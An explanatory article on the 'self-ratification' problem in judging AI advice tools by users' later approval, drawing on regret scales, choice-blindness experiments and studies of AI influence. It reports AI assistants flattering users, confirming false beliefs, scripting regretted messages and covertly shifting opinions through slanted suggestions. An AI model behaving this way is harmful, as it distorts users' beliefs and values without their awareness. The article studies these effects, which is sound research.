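# The Self-Ratification Problem in Judging AI Aids by Their Users' Later Endorsement

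## What later endorsement is meant to show

The self-ratification problem arises in evaluating AI systems that help people make personal choices. One way to judge such a system is to ask its users, weeks or months later, whether they still approve of what they chose. But the system may have changed what its users care about, or how strictly they judge. Their approval then rests partly on standards that the system helped to form, so a high approval rate is not enough to show that the choices were good.

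An AI aid is an AI system that a person uses to think through or make a choice. It may be a general chat assistant or a tool for one kind of decision. For example, when someone unsure whether to leave a job describes the situation, the aid sets out options, gives facts about likely consequences, prompts the person to consider what matters most, and often recommends something. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classed roughly 6% of about 639,000 conversations with Claude, the AI company's chat assistant, as requests for personal guidance. Of those, 26% were about careers.

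People also report acting on the advice they get from AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 2,302 UK residents, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of these participants said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of a comparison group who had only chatted with the model about hobbies, which suggests that a single self-reported figure is limited evidence. The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the hobby chats.

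### Why evaluators ask afterward

An evaluator can check a route planner against the map, but a choice between a secure job and a more interesting one has no single correct answer, because two people with the same facts can reasonably choose differently. Medicine has long dealt with such choices. *The Meaning of Screening* describes patient decision aids as serving decisions that depend on the patient's preferences and have no "correct" medical option.

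If the right answer depends partly on the user's values, the user is an obvious person to ask whether the AI's help was good. They live with the result, and they know things about their own life that an outside assessor won't learn from a transcript. There is also a moral reason to ask them, since an expert panel that graded career choices would be substituting its own priorities for the user's. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, takes the view that each person must discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its value judgments for the user's risks disempowering them, even when the substitution is well-intentioned.

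Asking users for their judgment immediately would be simpler, but flattery easily wins immediate approval. In feedback data from Claude users, conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as carrying a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, value judgments or actions received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the baseline. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later expressed regret, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". People who click a rating button may differ from those who don't, and the researchers acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a conversation can please users without being good.

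Anthropic reports something similar in the advice Claude gives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. The overall rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's first answer. Users can still reject bad advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications.

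Evaluators wait for later reflective endorsement, which is a person's considered approval of a choice some time after making it. The delay gives consequences time to appear and good feelings about the conversation time to fade. This measure differs from satisfaction with the aid because it concerns the choice itself. A user may have enjoyed every session and still wish they had stayed in their old job. Anthropic has proposed follow-up interviews of this general sort, because transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead.

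### The Decision Regret Scale

Medicine has a standard questionnaire for the purpose, published in 2003: the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale*, which measures "distress or remorse" after a healthcare decision. People think back to one particular decision and respond to five statements, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Three of the statements are favourable:

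- Item 1: "It was the right decision"
- Item 3, in paraphrase: given a second chance, the person would choose the same way
- Item 5: "The decision was a wise one"

Two are unfavourable:

- Item 2: "I regret the choice that was made"
- Item 4: "The choice did me a lot of harm"

To score the answers, the researcher first reverses items 2 and 4 (a 5 becomes a 1, a 4 becomes a 2), so that a higher number means more regret on every item. The researcher then subtracts 1 from each item, multiplies by 25, and averages the five results. The final score runs from 0, no regret, to 100. A patient who answers 2, 4, 2, 5, 2 has item scores of 25, 25, 25, 0 and 25, and a final score of 20.

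The reversal is easy to miss. The scoring note in PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, an entry in a catalogue of research protocols, omits it and uses a sum instead of an average. Under that note, a patient with no regret would score 200 and a patient with the most regret would score 300, although the scale should stop at 100. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* includes the reversal and classifies any score above 25 as high regret. That is a low threshold, since someone who mildly approves on every item scores exactly 25.

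Trials usually wait before asking people whether they regret a decision. In *The comparative effectiveness of decision aids in diverse populations*, the plan for a trial in early prostate cancer, patients report their uncertainty about the decision right after the consultation and complete the regret scale at 12 months. The PhenX Toolkit advises waiting until the person can reflect on the decision's effects, and warns against using the scale for an ongoing process such as a treatment plan. The warning also applies to AI aids, since many people consult a chat assistant about their career over weeks and make a series of small decisions rather than a single choice.

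The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) pooled 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, the aids raised knowledge by about 12 points out of 100, and patients who had them were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. Regret did not differ significantly. The aided groups scored 1.23 points lower, with a confidence interval from 3.05 lower to 0.59 higher, across 22 trials and 3,707 people. *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids*, which covers breast reconstruction, also found no significant difference in regret, in three trials.

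Part of the reason may be that there is little regret to remove. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* cites an average regret score of 16.5 across 44 studies, and an average of 59% of patients reporting no regret across 14 studies. The Cochrane reviewers list regret among adverse outcomes, so their finding means that the aids did not leave people with more regret. An evaluator who takes later approval as proof that an AI aid did good is drawing a stronger conclusion than that.

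A regret score also mixes two things that *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* separates: self-blame for having decided badly and the knowledge that another option would have turned out better. A patient can decide carefully and still have a bad outcome. In *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret*, Oman, Durand and colleagues (2022) found regret hard to assess in a study of breast cancer surgery, where asking about it affected the patient.

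### Reliance that a person would endorse

A related idea appears in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for the values and behaviour of its AI system, Claude, and which the company uses in training. On dependence, it states: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and does not want to learn how to write it. It treats the case differently if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is not in the person's interest.

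The "would endorse" test applies to reliance, while the regret scale applies to a single choice. The test is also hypothetical, so an evaluator cannot observe its result directly. A follow-up survey is the obvious substitute, but the wording leaves open which version of the person does the endorsing. Suppose someone has let Claude write all their letters for a year and no longer cares whether they can write a good one. They would approve of the arrangement if asked today, but might have been dismayed if asked before it began.

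### An invented study of a career aid

In a hypothetical study with invented numbers, researchers recruit people facing a career decision, such as whether to accept an offer or retrain. A randomly chosen half use an AI aid that helps them think the decision through, and the other half, the control group, decide without it. Six months later, everyone rates their choice from 0 to 10. The aid's users average 7.5 and the control group averages 6.0.

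Random assignment deals with one worry, that the aid attracted people who were more careful or more cheerful to begin with. It does not show how the aid produced a gap of 1.5 points. Each rating depends on the choice and also on the person's standards, meaning the values, criteria and rating habits by which they judge whether a choice was good. Several things could be at work, alone or together:

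- Users chose better. The aid brought up an option they had overlooked, and they now have work that suits what they wanted all along. The part of the rise that comes from better choices, with standards held fixed, is the choice effect.
- Users judge differently. Over several sessions the aid kept returning to meaning and personal growth, and people who used to put salary first now put it third. The part of the rise that comes from changed standards, with choices held fixed, is the standard effect.
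- Users give higher numbers. After weeks of scoring options with the aid, a person may call a 7.5 what they would once have called a 6. This too belongs to the standard effect, since rating habits are among a person's standards.
- Users chose no better but carried the choice out better, because the aid also helped them negotiate pay and plan the first month.
- Users hold false beliefs about the alternatives. The aid painted too bleak a picture of the job they turned down.
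- Users are rating the help. They remember patient conversations at a hard time, and some of the gratitude spills over onto the choice.
- Disappointed users stopped answering. Luettgau and colleagues got about 95% of their participants back after two to three weeks, with no sign that the groups dropped out at different rates. Six months gives people far longer to drift away.
- The sample was small and the gap is partly chance.

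An aid could also lower ratings by teaching people to expect more from work, and the 7.5 would then understate how much better their choices were. An evaluator who has only the two averages cannot tell whether an aid was good and made its users more demanding, or was mediocre and made them easier to please.

### Self-ratification

Self-ratification occurs when an aid helps produce the standards by which its users later approve its results. It comes in degrees, and it weakens the evidence from their approval only to the extent that the approval depends on the change in standards. If a user came to care more about meaning but would have liked their new job just as much under their old priorities, their approval still counts as evidence. Self-ratification doesn't require anyone to intend it, and the user's approval is sincere.

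An experiment on an ordinary patient decision aid shows how the loop could start. In *Anticipated regret in shared decision-making*, researchers gave participants one of two aids for choosing between breast cancer operations: a standard version, or one with regret built into it. Regret played a part in the decision for 78% of those with the altered aid and 65% of those with the standard one. Of those with the altered aid, 91% chose lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and spares most of the breast, compared with 77% of the others. The rest chose mastectomy, the removal of the breast. Suppose an evaluator gave both groups the Decision Regret Scale a year later. The group with the altered aid would be answering questions about regret, which its aid had taught it to weigh. A lower score in that group might mean that people had chosen more wisely, or that the aid had steered them toward choices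 that score well on the scale.

Kim (2026) describes a closely related problem in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, a blog post that offers an argument but no experiment. An AI system infers from someone's language that they are anxious, and the inference changes the questions and explanations that follow. Later, the person's own account matches the inference more closely. The system may have been right from the start, or it may have changed the person's condition, or only how they describe it. Kim calls this "post-deployment criterion endogeneity" because the output being tested has entered the process that generates the test. Kim is concerned with the accuracy of predictions about a mind, and self-ratification with approval of a choice, but both break the assumption that the later evidence arose independently of the thing being evaluated.

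Flattery and self-ratification are different failures, and self-ratification can happen without flattery. A flattering reply endorses what the user already thinks and can leave their standards unchanged, so there is a fair chance they will recognize the flattery once events prove them wrong. Anthropic's classifier judged replies by whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. An aid that frankly and firmly argued a user out of caring about job security could do well on all four criteria. Asking for the user's endorsement later also helps less with self-ratification, because the user may still hold the new standard after six months.

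Self-ratification can also happen without a lie. When an AI gives a user a false belief about the job market, correcting that belief may be enough to undo the user's approval. Sharma and colleagues describe a case in which the user's facts stay correct. Someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest rightly believes that the forest matters ecologically, but while talking with an AI comes under unconscious pressure to think that economic needs should override environmental protection. There is no factual error to correct, because what changed is how the person weighs the forest against economic needs.

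Self-ratification is hardest to distinguish from ordinary learning, which also changes people's standards, often for the better. A person with a good mentor comes away with new ideas about what makes a career worthwhile, and nobody thinks the mentor did anything wrong. One event can be both, because learning depends on whether the new standards are an improvement, while self-ratification depends on where they came from and what they are then used to approve. The mentor's former pupil and a convert to a sect may both say a year later that they are glad of the change, so their gladness cannot show which of them was well advised. A common test in writing on nudges, that an influence should leave people better off as judged by themselves, has the same problem, since a person may judge differently before and after the influence.

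## Finding out whether the aid changes its users' standards

Before judging whether a change in standards was for the better, an evaluator has to find out whether the aid changed them at all. Approval ratings alone cannot show this, however many people respond, and the reason is easier to see with some notation.

### Splitting the gap

E(c, s) is the average approval that people with standards s give to choices c. In the invented career study, c1 is the set of choices that the aid's users made, and s1 is the standards they held six months later, when they rated those choices. For the control group, c0 and s0 are the corresponding choices and standards. The researchers observed E(c1, s1) = 7.5 and E(c0, s0) = 6.0, a gap of 1.5 points.

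Splitting the gap requires a quantity that nobody in the study measured. E(c1, s0) is the approval that the users' choices would get from people who judge by the control group's standards. Subtracting it and adding it back changes nothing:

E(c1, s1) − E(c0, s0) = E(c1, s1) − E(c1, s0) + E(c1, s0) − E(c0, s0)

Grouping the four terms into pairs gives the two effects:

- Choice effect = E(c1, s0) − E(c0, s0), with the standards fixed at s0
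- Standard effect = E(c1, s1) − E(c1, s0), with the choices fixed at c1

The two parts always add up to the observed gap, whatever the value of E(c1, s0), so the gap can't show how large each part is. If E(c1, s0) is 7.3, the users chose better than the control group by 1.3 points, and changed standards account for the other 0.2. If it is 5.8, the users chose worse by 0.2 points, and changed standards added 1.7. The questionnaire results would be the same in both cases, because each group rated only its own choices by its own standards. The study therefore yields two of the three averages the evaluator needs, and E(c1, s0) is missing. Recruiting more people would make the two averages more precise but would not supply the third.

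The split also depends on which standards the evaluator holds fixed. Suppose the aid with the 5.8 persuaded people to care more about meaningful work and then steered them toward meaningful, badly paid jobs. The full set of averages might look like this:

| | Judged by the control group's standards (s0) | Judged by the users' standards (s1) |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's choices (c0) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
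| Users' choices (c1) | 5.8 | 7.5 |

The users chose worse by 0.2 points by the control group's standards, but better by 2.5 points by their own. The results differ because the choices the aid encouraged fit the standards it encouraged. The definitions above hold the standards at s0, which is the cautious convention, because at s1 the aid is judged partly by standards it helped to form. Someone who thinks the users' new standards are wiser will prefer the right-hand column, and arithmetic can't resolve that disagreement. Researchers can fill the empty cells, for example by crossed judging, in which each group also rates the other's choices.

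s0 refers to the control group's standards at the time of the questionnaire, which may differ from the standards they started with. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites several studies in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, and a rejected one less. Someone who took a job without any aid will often have grown fond of it by the time they answer the questionnaire. The standard effect includes only the additional change that the aid caused.

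False beliefs about the rejected option can also raise approval, and E(c, s) does not include them. An evaluator can and should check these beliefs against the facts early, or they will mistake the beliefs' influence for a choice effect or a standard effect.

Experiments on how well people track their own judgments give good reason not to rely on users' reports of whether the aid changed how they judge their choice, though asking them would be the easiest way to look for a standard effect.

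### Choice blindness

Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden test how well people know their own choices by secretly swapping a choice for its opposite. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, a card with the opposite face was hidden behind each visible one, so when the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter could slide the other one across the table. The participant picked it up and explained why they had chosen it.

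Participants caught 46 of the 354 switches as they happened, or 13%. Including people who said in an interview afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to at most 26%. Whether the two faces looked alike made no difference. Extra time helped a little, but even people with unlimited time to study two dissimilar faces caught no more than 27% of the switches on the spot.

The researchers then compared explanations for the switched faces with explanations for faces that the participants had actually chosen. Raters who didn't know which were which found them equally confident, detailed and emotional. Some explanations fitted only the substituted face, as when a person who had picked a blonde woman praised her dark hair. Others still reflected the original choice, as when a participant mentioned a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. Johansson and colleagues call the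 effect choice blindness.

This experiment bears on follow-up interviews because people can evidently give a sensible reason for a choice they never made. An evaluator who asks a user why they approve of their new job will probably hear a sensible reason too. Nobody's standards had to change to produce the experiment's result, though, and choosing between photographs of two strangers matters little to anyone.

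The effect extends to moral and political opinions, which people might be expected to know better. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey on moral principles and dilemmas then in the news. They used a magic trick to reverse two of each person's answers, then recorded whether people would endorse and argue for the reversed views. They found that 69% of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had stated moments before. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered survey answers during a Swedish general election to place respondents in the rival political camp. Respondents detected at most 22% of the altered answers.

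In both of those studies the researchers revealed the trick soon afterwards and showed people their original answers, so nobody could tell whether the false views would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week before revealing it. In their first experiment, 140 people from the Lund campus rated their agreement with 12 proposals on a tablet. The proposals covered health care, education and the environment, and one was to return Swedish schools from local to national control. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person. The tablet had moved two of them across the midpoint of the scale, turning agreement into disagreement or the reverse. Participants could change any answer with a button, which the experimenter pointed out to anyone who hesitated, but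 they let about half of the altered answers stand.

The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to read out and confirm each answer, and the other half to also explain why they held the view. Everyone rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later. Attitudes shifted in both groups, and the shift was still present after a week. It was considerably larger among the people who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern. People with stronger analytical skills corrected more of the false answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

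A week is much shorter than six months, and the effect does not always last even a week. Strandberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with faces in which the change in preference had disappeared after a week. Changes in political views may last longer because people can rehearse arguments for them, though that is only a guess.

A reflective AI aid also asks its users to give reasons for their views. It often restates what a person seems to care about, perhaps that growth matters more to them than security, and invites them to say more. If the restatement is slightly wrong and the user doesn't correct it, they go on to argue for a priority they did not have when the conversation began. The Lund researchers did not test an AI aid, and their reversed answers were far cruder than a slanted summary would be. Still, their result suggests that an aid that asks users to explain their reasons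 could change their standards more than one that only recommends an option. That is awkward for designers, because prompting people to reason is usually what makes an aid look respectful of their judgment.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran live and online versions of the political experiment in Argentina and, unlike the Swedish study, found no change in voting intentions. Their participants reported less confidence in the switched answers than in the untouched ones, even when they had not noticed the switch, whereas people in the experiment on faces sounded equally certain either way. If the Argentine finding carried over to AI aids, confidence ratings might pick up something that direct questions miss. *Depolarizing American voters*, which gave US voters false feedback about their survey answers, claims only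 that the feedback made them see themselves as more open to competing candidates "at least momentarily".

### Writing assistants that take a side

All these experiments depend on lying to participants about what they said. An AI system can influence people without lying, and the clearest demonstrations come from writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its words one at a time or ignore them. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. For one group, hidden instructions made it argue that social media is good for society, and for the other,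 that it is bad.

A separate panel of 500 people then labelled the posts sentence by sentence. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and participants with the critical assistant were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains some of this shift, since the fastest writers shifted the most. But people who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post shifted too, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

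The more important result for an evaluator came from a survey after the writing task. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of people who had written with the favourable assistant. The two assistants moved opinion in opposite directions, by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations on the researchers' scale, which are small effects by the usual conventions. Because the directions differed, merely writing with an AI cannot explain the shifts.

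An evaluator could borrow this arrangement by building two versions of a career aid, one leaning toward security and the other toward personal growth, and assigning people to them at random. Some weeks later, the evaluator would ask both groups what makes a job worth having, without mentioning the job each person chose. If the groups' answers differed in the same direction as their aids, the evaluator would know that an aid of this kind can move its users' standards. To learn whether the released version does so, the evaluator would need to compare its users with people who had no aid.

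Most participants in the writing experiment did not notice that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. When the assistant shared the writer's view, 10% noticed. When it opposed their view, 30% noticed, and more than half still agreed that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable. About 20% of the people it opposed thought that it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 34% of those it agreed with. Part of that difference may reflect accurate self-knowledge, because people accepted fewer suggestions from an assistant that disagreed with them.

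Jakesch and colleagues did not record participants' opinions before the task because they worried that people would then feel committed to them. Instead, they asked participants at the end of the study what they had thought beforehand. These answers also differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant people had used. An evaluator who asks users to recall their earlier standards may have the same problem, because the aid may have changed their memories as well as their opinions. Recording standards beforehand avoids this, but users may interpret the rating scale differently when they are asked again, a problem known as response shift.

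Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports on two experiments with 2,582 participants by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the 2023 study. In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, some wrote unaided, and some had no assistant but first read a list of the AI's arguments. Afterwards everyone answered questions about testing, mixed with questions on unrelated topics to disguise the purpose.

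On a five-point scale, the people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group did. The roughly 30% of them who never accepted a suggestion also shifted. The assistant changed people's views more than the list of arguments did, so new information cannot fully explain the shift.

The other experiment, by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, dealt with a weakness of the 2023 design by recording the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned left or right depending on the topic. People who used it moved from their recorded opinions toward its position, and the control group did not. Most people who saw the slanted suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and a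 majority firmly denied that it had influenced them.

The same research group ran all these studies, so independent replications would add more than another experiment from Cornell. The new experiments also measured only short-term effects. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that they were not designed to show why writing with the assistant changes minds, but she offered several possible explanations. People may adjust their stated views to match what they have just written, or infer their views from their own text. The suggested arguments may also come to mind more easily for a while. If so, much of the shift could fade within days, whereas a view inferred from one's own words has no obvious reason to fade.

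The writing experiments show that brief contact with a slanted AI can measurably shift people's opinions, and that most people can't tell it happened. But unlike the career study, they measured opinions on issues like fracking, not the standards people use to judge their own careers, and no participant rated a choice of their own. Whether the same holds for priorities that someone has lived by for twenty years is an open question, and a user's denial that the aid changed those priorities does little to answer it.

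### Whether a warning protects people

In the experiment on four political topics, telling participants that the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift, whether Williams-Ceci and colleagues told them before they started writing or immediately afterwards. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside each suggestion to work.

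*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with a different result, in which warnings of partisan bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. The participants were 2,144 Americans, recruited in December 2025 and January 2026, whose views on an economic policy differed from the consensus among economists. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to persuade them of the consensus view while remaining truthful. Beforehand, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen, and another quarter read that such models have biases which AI companies try to correct. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed, in some cases next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

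The results may conflict because the chatbot argued openly, so people knew what to resist, whereas the writing assistant only finished their sentences. The partisan warning also gave people a motive to resist by associating the AI with political opponents. A career aid is closer to the writing assistant in both respects, because it may influence users through the questions it asks and they have no opposing side to suspect. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a notice such as "this tool may affect your priorities" has dealt with the problem.

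A warning can work without leaving people with better standards. In the ChatGPT experiment, the warning made people less receptive to arguments for a position that most economists share, though the model had instructions to keep those arguments truthful. A user who has learned to discount everything an aid says may judge their choices just as badly, and without its help.

The failure of the debriefing after the task is the more worrying finding for anyone who measures later endorsement. It suggests that people can learn that an influence was slanted and still keep the view it gave them. So if users still approve of their choices after hearing how the aid works, their approval may be well founded, or the disclosure may have come too late to undo the aid's influence.

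### Moral advice

Moral judgments are closer to personal standards than views on fracking are. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found that ChatGPT's advice on moral questions was inconsistent but still influenced people's judgments, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. People underestimated this influence.

A chatbot that gives conflicting advice on the same question will lead some of the people who follow it away from the right answer, whichever that is, and they are no better able to notice than anyone else. If its advice were always sound, its influence might count as moral education, and one could argue about whether the users' unawareness did any harm.

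A later paper both supports and limits this finding. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 participants in all and found that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's. Some decisions were resistant to the advice, particularly those based on negative emotions. The influence extended beyond moral questions, but advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect. People who worried more about being wrong were easier to sway, whereas trust in AI made no difference.

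By Ikeda's account, users' fear of making a mistake is a better guide to whom an evaluator should worry about than how far they trust the aid. That fear is presumably common among people who consult an AI before leaving a job. The comparison with experts also shows that AI is not uniquely persuasive. A human careers adviser could produce a standard effect too, though one adviser sees far fewer people than a chatbot does.

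A changed verdict does not prove that a person's standards have changed. Someone who reverses their view of a dilemma after reading advice may have noticed a consideration they had missed, while caring about the same things as before. To tell the difference, researchers could give the person new cases that the chatbot never discussed. Suppose the chatbot persuades a user to put honesty above loyalty in one story. If the user also does so in five unrelated stories, and similar people without the advice do not, the user's standards have probably changed. For a career aid, researchers could ask users to rate several fictional job offers that differ in pay, security and interest, and work out from the ratings how much weight users give to each.

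### Distortion in ordinary conversations

In most of these experiments researchers had tilted the AI on purpose. Sharma and colleagues looked instead at ordinary use, in their sample of Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They searched for three kinds of distortion, which correspond fairly well to the parts of the formula:

| Kind of distortion | What happens | Part of the formula | Conversations with visible signs that it had happened |
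|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to hold false beliefs | None (beliefs have no term) | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The AI's verdicts on right and wrong replace the user's | Standards, s | None found |
| Action distortion | The AI makes or scripts a choice that does not fit the user's values | Choices, c | 0.018% |

The forest development case described earlier is an example of value judgment distortion. If the person had instead believed an AI that wrongly told them the land was only degraded scrubland, that would be reality distortion. If they had valued the forest and known the facts, but submitted an AI-written public comment that misstated their position, that would be action distortion.

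A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. For instance, they counted conversations in which users handed their moral judgments over to Claude, whether or not the users would have reached the same verdicts alone. Severe potential for distortion was rare. It was most common for reality distortion, at 0.076% of conversations, and the rates for the other two kinds were between 0.01% and 0.1%. If there are a hundred million conversations a day, as the researchers assume, 0.076% would be about 76,000 a day.

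Averages like this understate the risk for an aid that deals with personal decisions. About 40% of the traffic concerned software development, where fewer than 1% of conversations had moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. The figure was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for those about health and wellness. An evaluator of a relationship aid should start from the 8%, though it measures potential for distortion rather than actual distortion.

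In these conversations, reality distortion usually began when Claude confirmed a belief the user already held, and Claude rarely invented things outright. The potential for distortion often grew as users built further claims on each confirmation. Where value judgments were at stake, Claude typically judged someone's character, such as by calling a partner "toxic" or "manipulative". Nearly all of these users had asked for a verdict, and they seldom pushed back. In the cases of potential action distortion, Claude most often wrote a complete script, such as a message ready to send.

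Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion get higher thumbs-up ratings than average. Where distortion visibly took place, conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs were still rated above average, but those with signs that a user had acted against their values, or had adopted a value judgment that wasn't theirs, were rated well below average. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the regret that often appears in such conversations. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less distorting reply. Even so, users seem to mark a conversation down when they have noticed the problem and to be content when they haven't.

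The researchers' case summaries show the same pattern. One covers about 50 instances of people sending AI-drafted messages to romantic interests, relatives or former partners. Many regretted sending them, and some told Claude that it had made them do stupid things. Another covers about 50 instances of people who had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies or other false accounts of their lives. Some cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Most said they still believed these accounts and expressed no regret, although the consequences included financial losses, legal jeopardy and isolation.

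In a follow-up survey of both groups, those who sent the messages would say they regretted it, which would correctly count against the AI. Many of those with false beliefs would say they stood by what they had done, which would count in the AI's favour, so later endorsement would fail as a measure in the cases where the harm was worst.

The contrast may come from how much corrective feedback people get, which is a simpler explanation than the kind of distortion involved. Someone who sends a clumsy message to a former partner gets an answer within hours, often an angry one, and learns from it. A person who believes that the police are watching them gets no comparable correction, since almost any event can seem to fit the belief. Career decisions lie between these extremes, because a person who takes a new job learns plenty about it but hardly anything about the job they turned down.

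The empty cell in the table, where Sharma and colleagues found no visible case of value judgment distortion, is the most relevant to self-ratification and the hardest to interpret. Their method depends on users expressing something like regret or resentment in the same conversation, and a user who has adopted the AI's standards and is happy with them would not do this. The researchers would therefore have found no cases whether Claude never changed anybody's values or changed many people's values so thoroughly that nobody objected. They warn against taking the result as evidence that no distortion occurred, and they compare the process to losing oneself in a relationship and realising it only years later.

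Their figures for the other kinds of distortion also need some caution. A small Claude model screened out conversations with little bearing on the question, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its grades fell within one step of a human grader's in more than 95% of test cases. That is a lenient test on a four-step scale, because grading a severe case as moderate counts as agreement. The screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations in validation, and the cluster summaries did not always match the transcripts. All the data come from Claude, which may attract different users and behave differently from other assistants.

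Each transcript also covers only one conversation, so the method would miss a shift in priorities that built up over thirty visits in steps too small to flag. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews with users, analysis of many sessions together, and randomized trials.

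## Deciding which changes of standard count against the aid

An aid that changes its users' standards is not necessarily at fault, since a good mentor changes them too. When a person approves of a choice after using the aid but would have disapproved before, the evaluator needs a rule for which judgment to use. Economists and philosophers have debated nearly the same question about nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice, such as putting the salads at the front of a cafeteria, that steer people without taking any option away.

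### "As judged by themselves"

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known answer in *Nudge* (2008), which holds that a nudge should make people better off, "as judged by themselves." They meant the phrase to limit what officials may do to people for their own good. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which has better information about the roads than the driver but lets the driver choose the destination.

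In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, the economist Sugden (2017) defends his earlier objection that this phrase has two meanings and that Thaler and Sunstein switch between them. In one sense, people judge for themselves in the ordinary way. For example, a student who knows she drinks more than she wants to would thank whoever helped her stop. That sense is clear, but it covers only people who admit to a self-control problem. In the other sense, the judge is an imagined version of the person who has all the facts, reasons perfectly and never gives in to temptation. This covers many more cases, but an expert has to work out what the imagined person would say. Sugden sees no psychological basis for assuming that a consistent set of preferences lies hidden beneath people's mistakes.

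To work out what the imagined person would say, an evaluator must also decide which of the real person's habits of thought are mistakes. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) describes a worker who could raise their pension contribution from £140 to £200 a month but cares much more about the present than about retirement. If that attitude is an error, the imagined worker won't have it and will welcome a nudge to save more, but if it is one of the worker's values, the nudge is an intrusion. The same ambiguity arises when evaluators of AI aids speak of what users "would endorse on reflection", which could mean the answer users give on the form or the answer of an idealized user whom the evaluator has partly invented.

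Sunstein answered Sugden by sorting the cases into three categories:

- The person already has a clear preference, and the nudge helps them act on it. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but forgets, so he is glad when his doctor sends him reminders.
- The person has a problem of self-control. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and he quits after the government puts graphic images on cigarette packets.
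- The person has no earlier preference, or the nudge changes the one they had. Thomas can't decide whether to have an operation. If his doctor dwells on what he could lose without it, he has the operation. If the doctor dwells on what he could lose by having it, he declines. Either way he is content.

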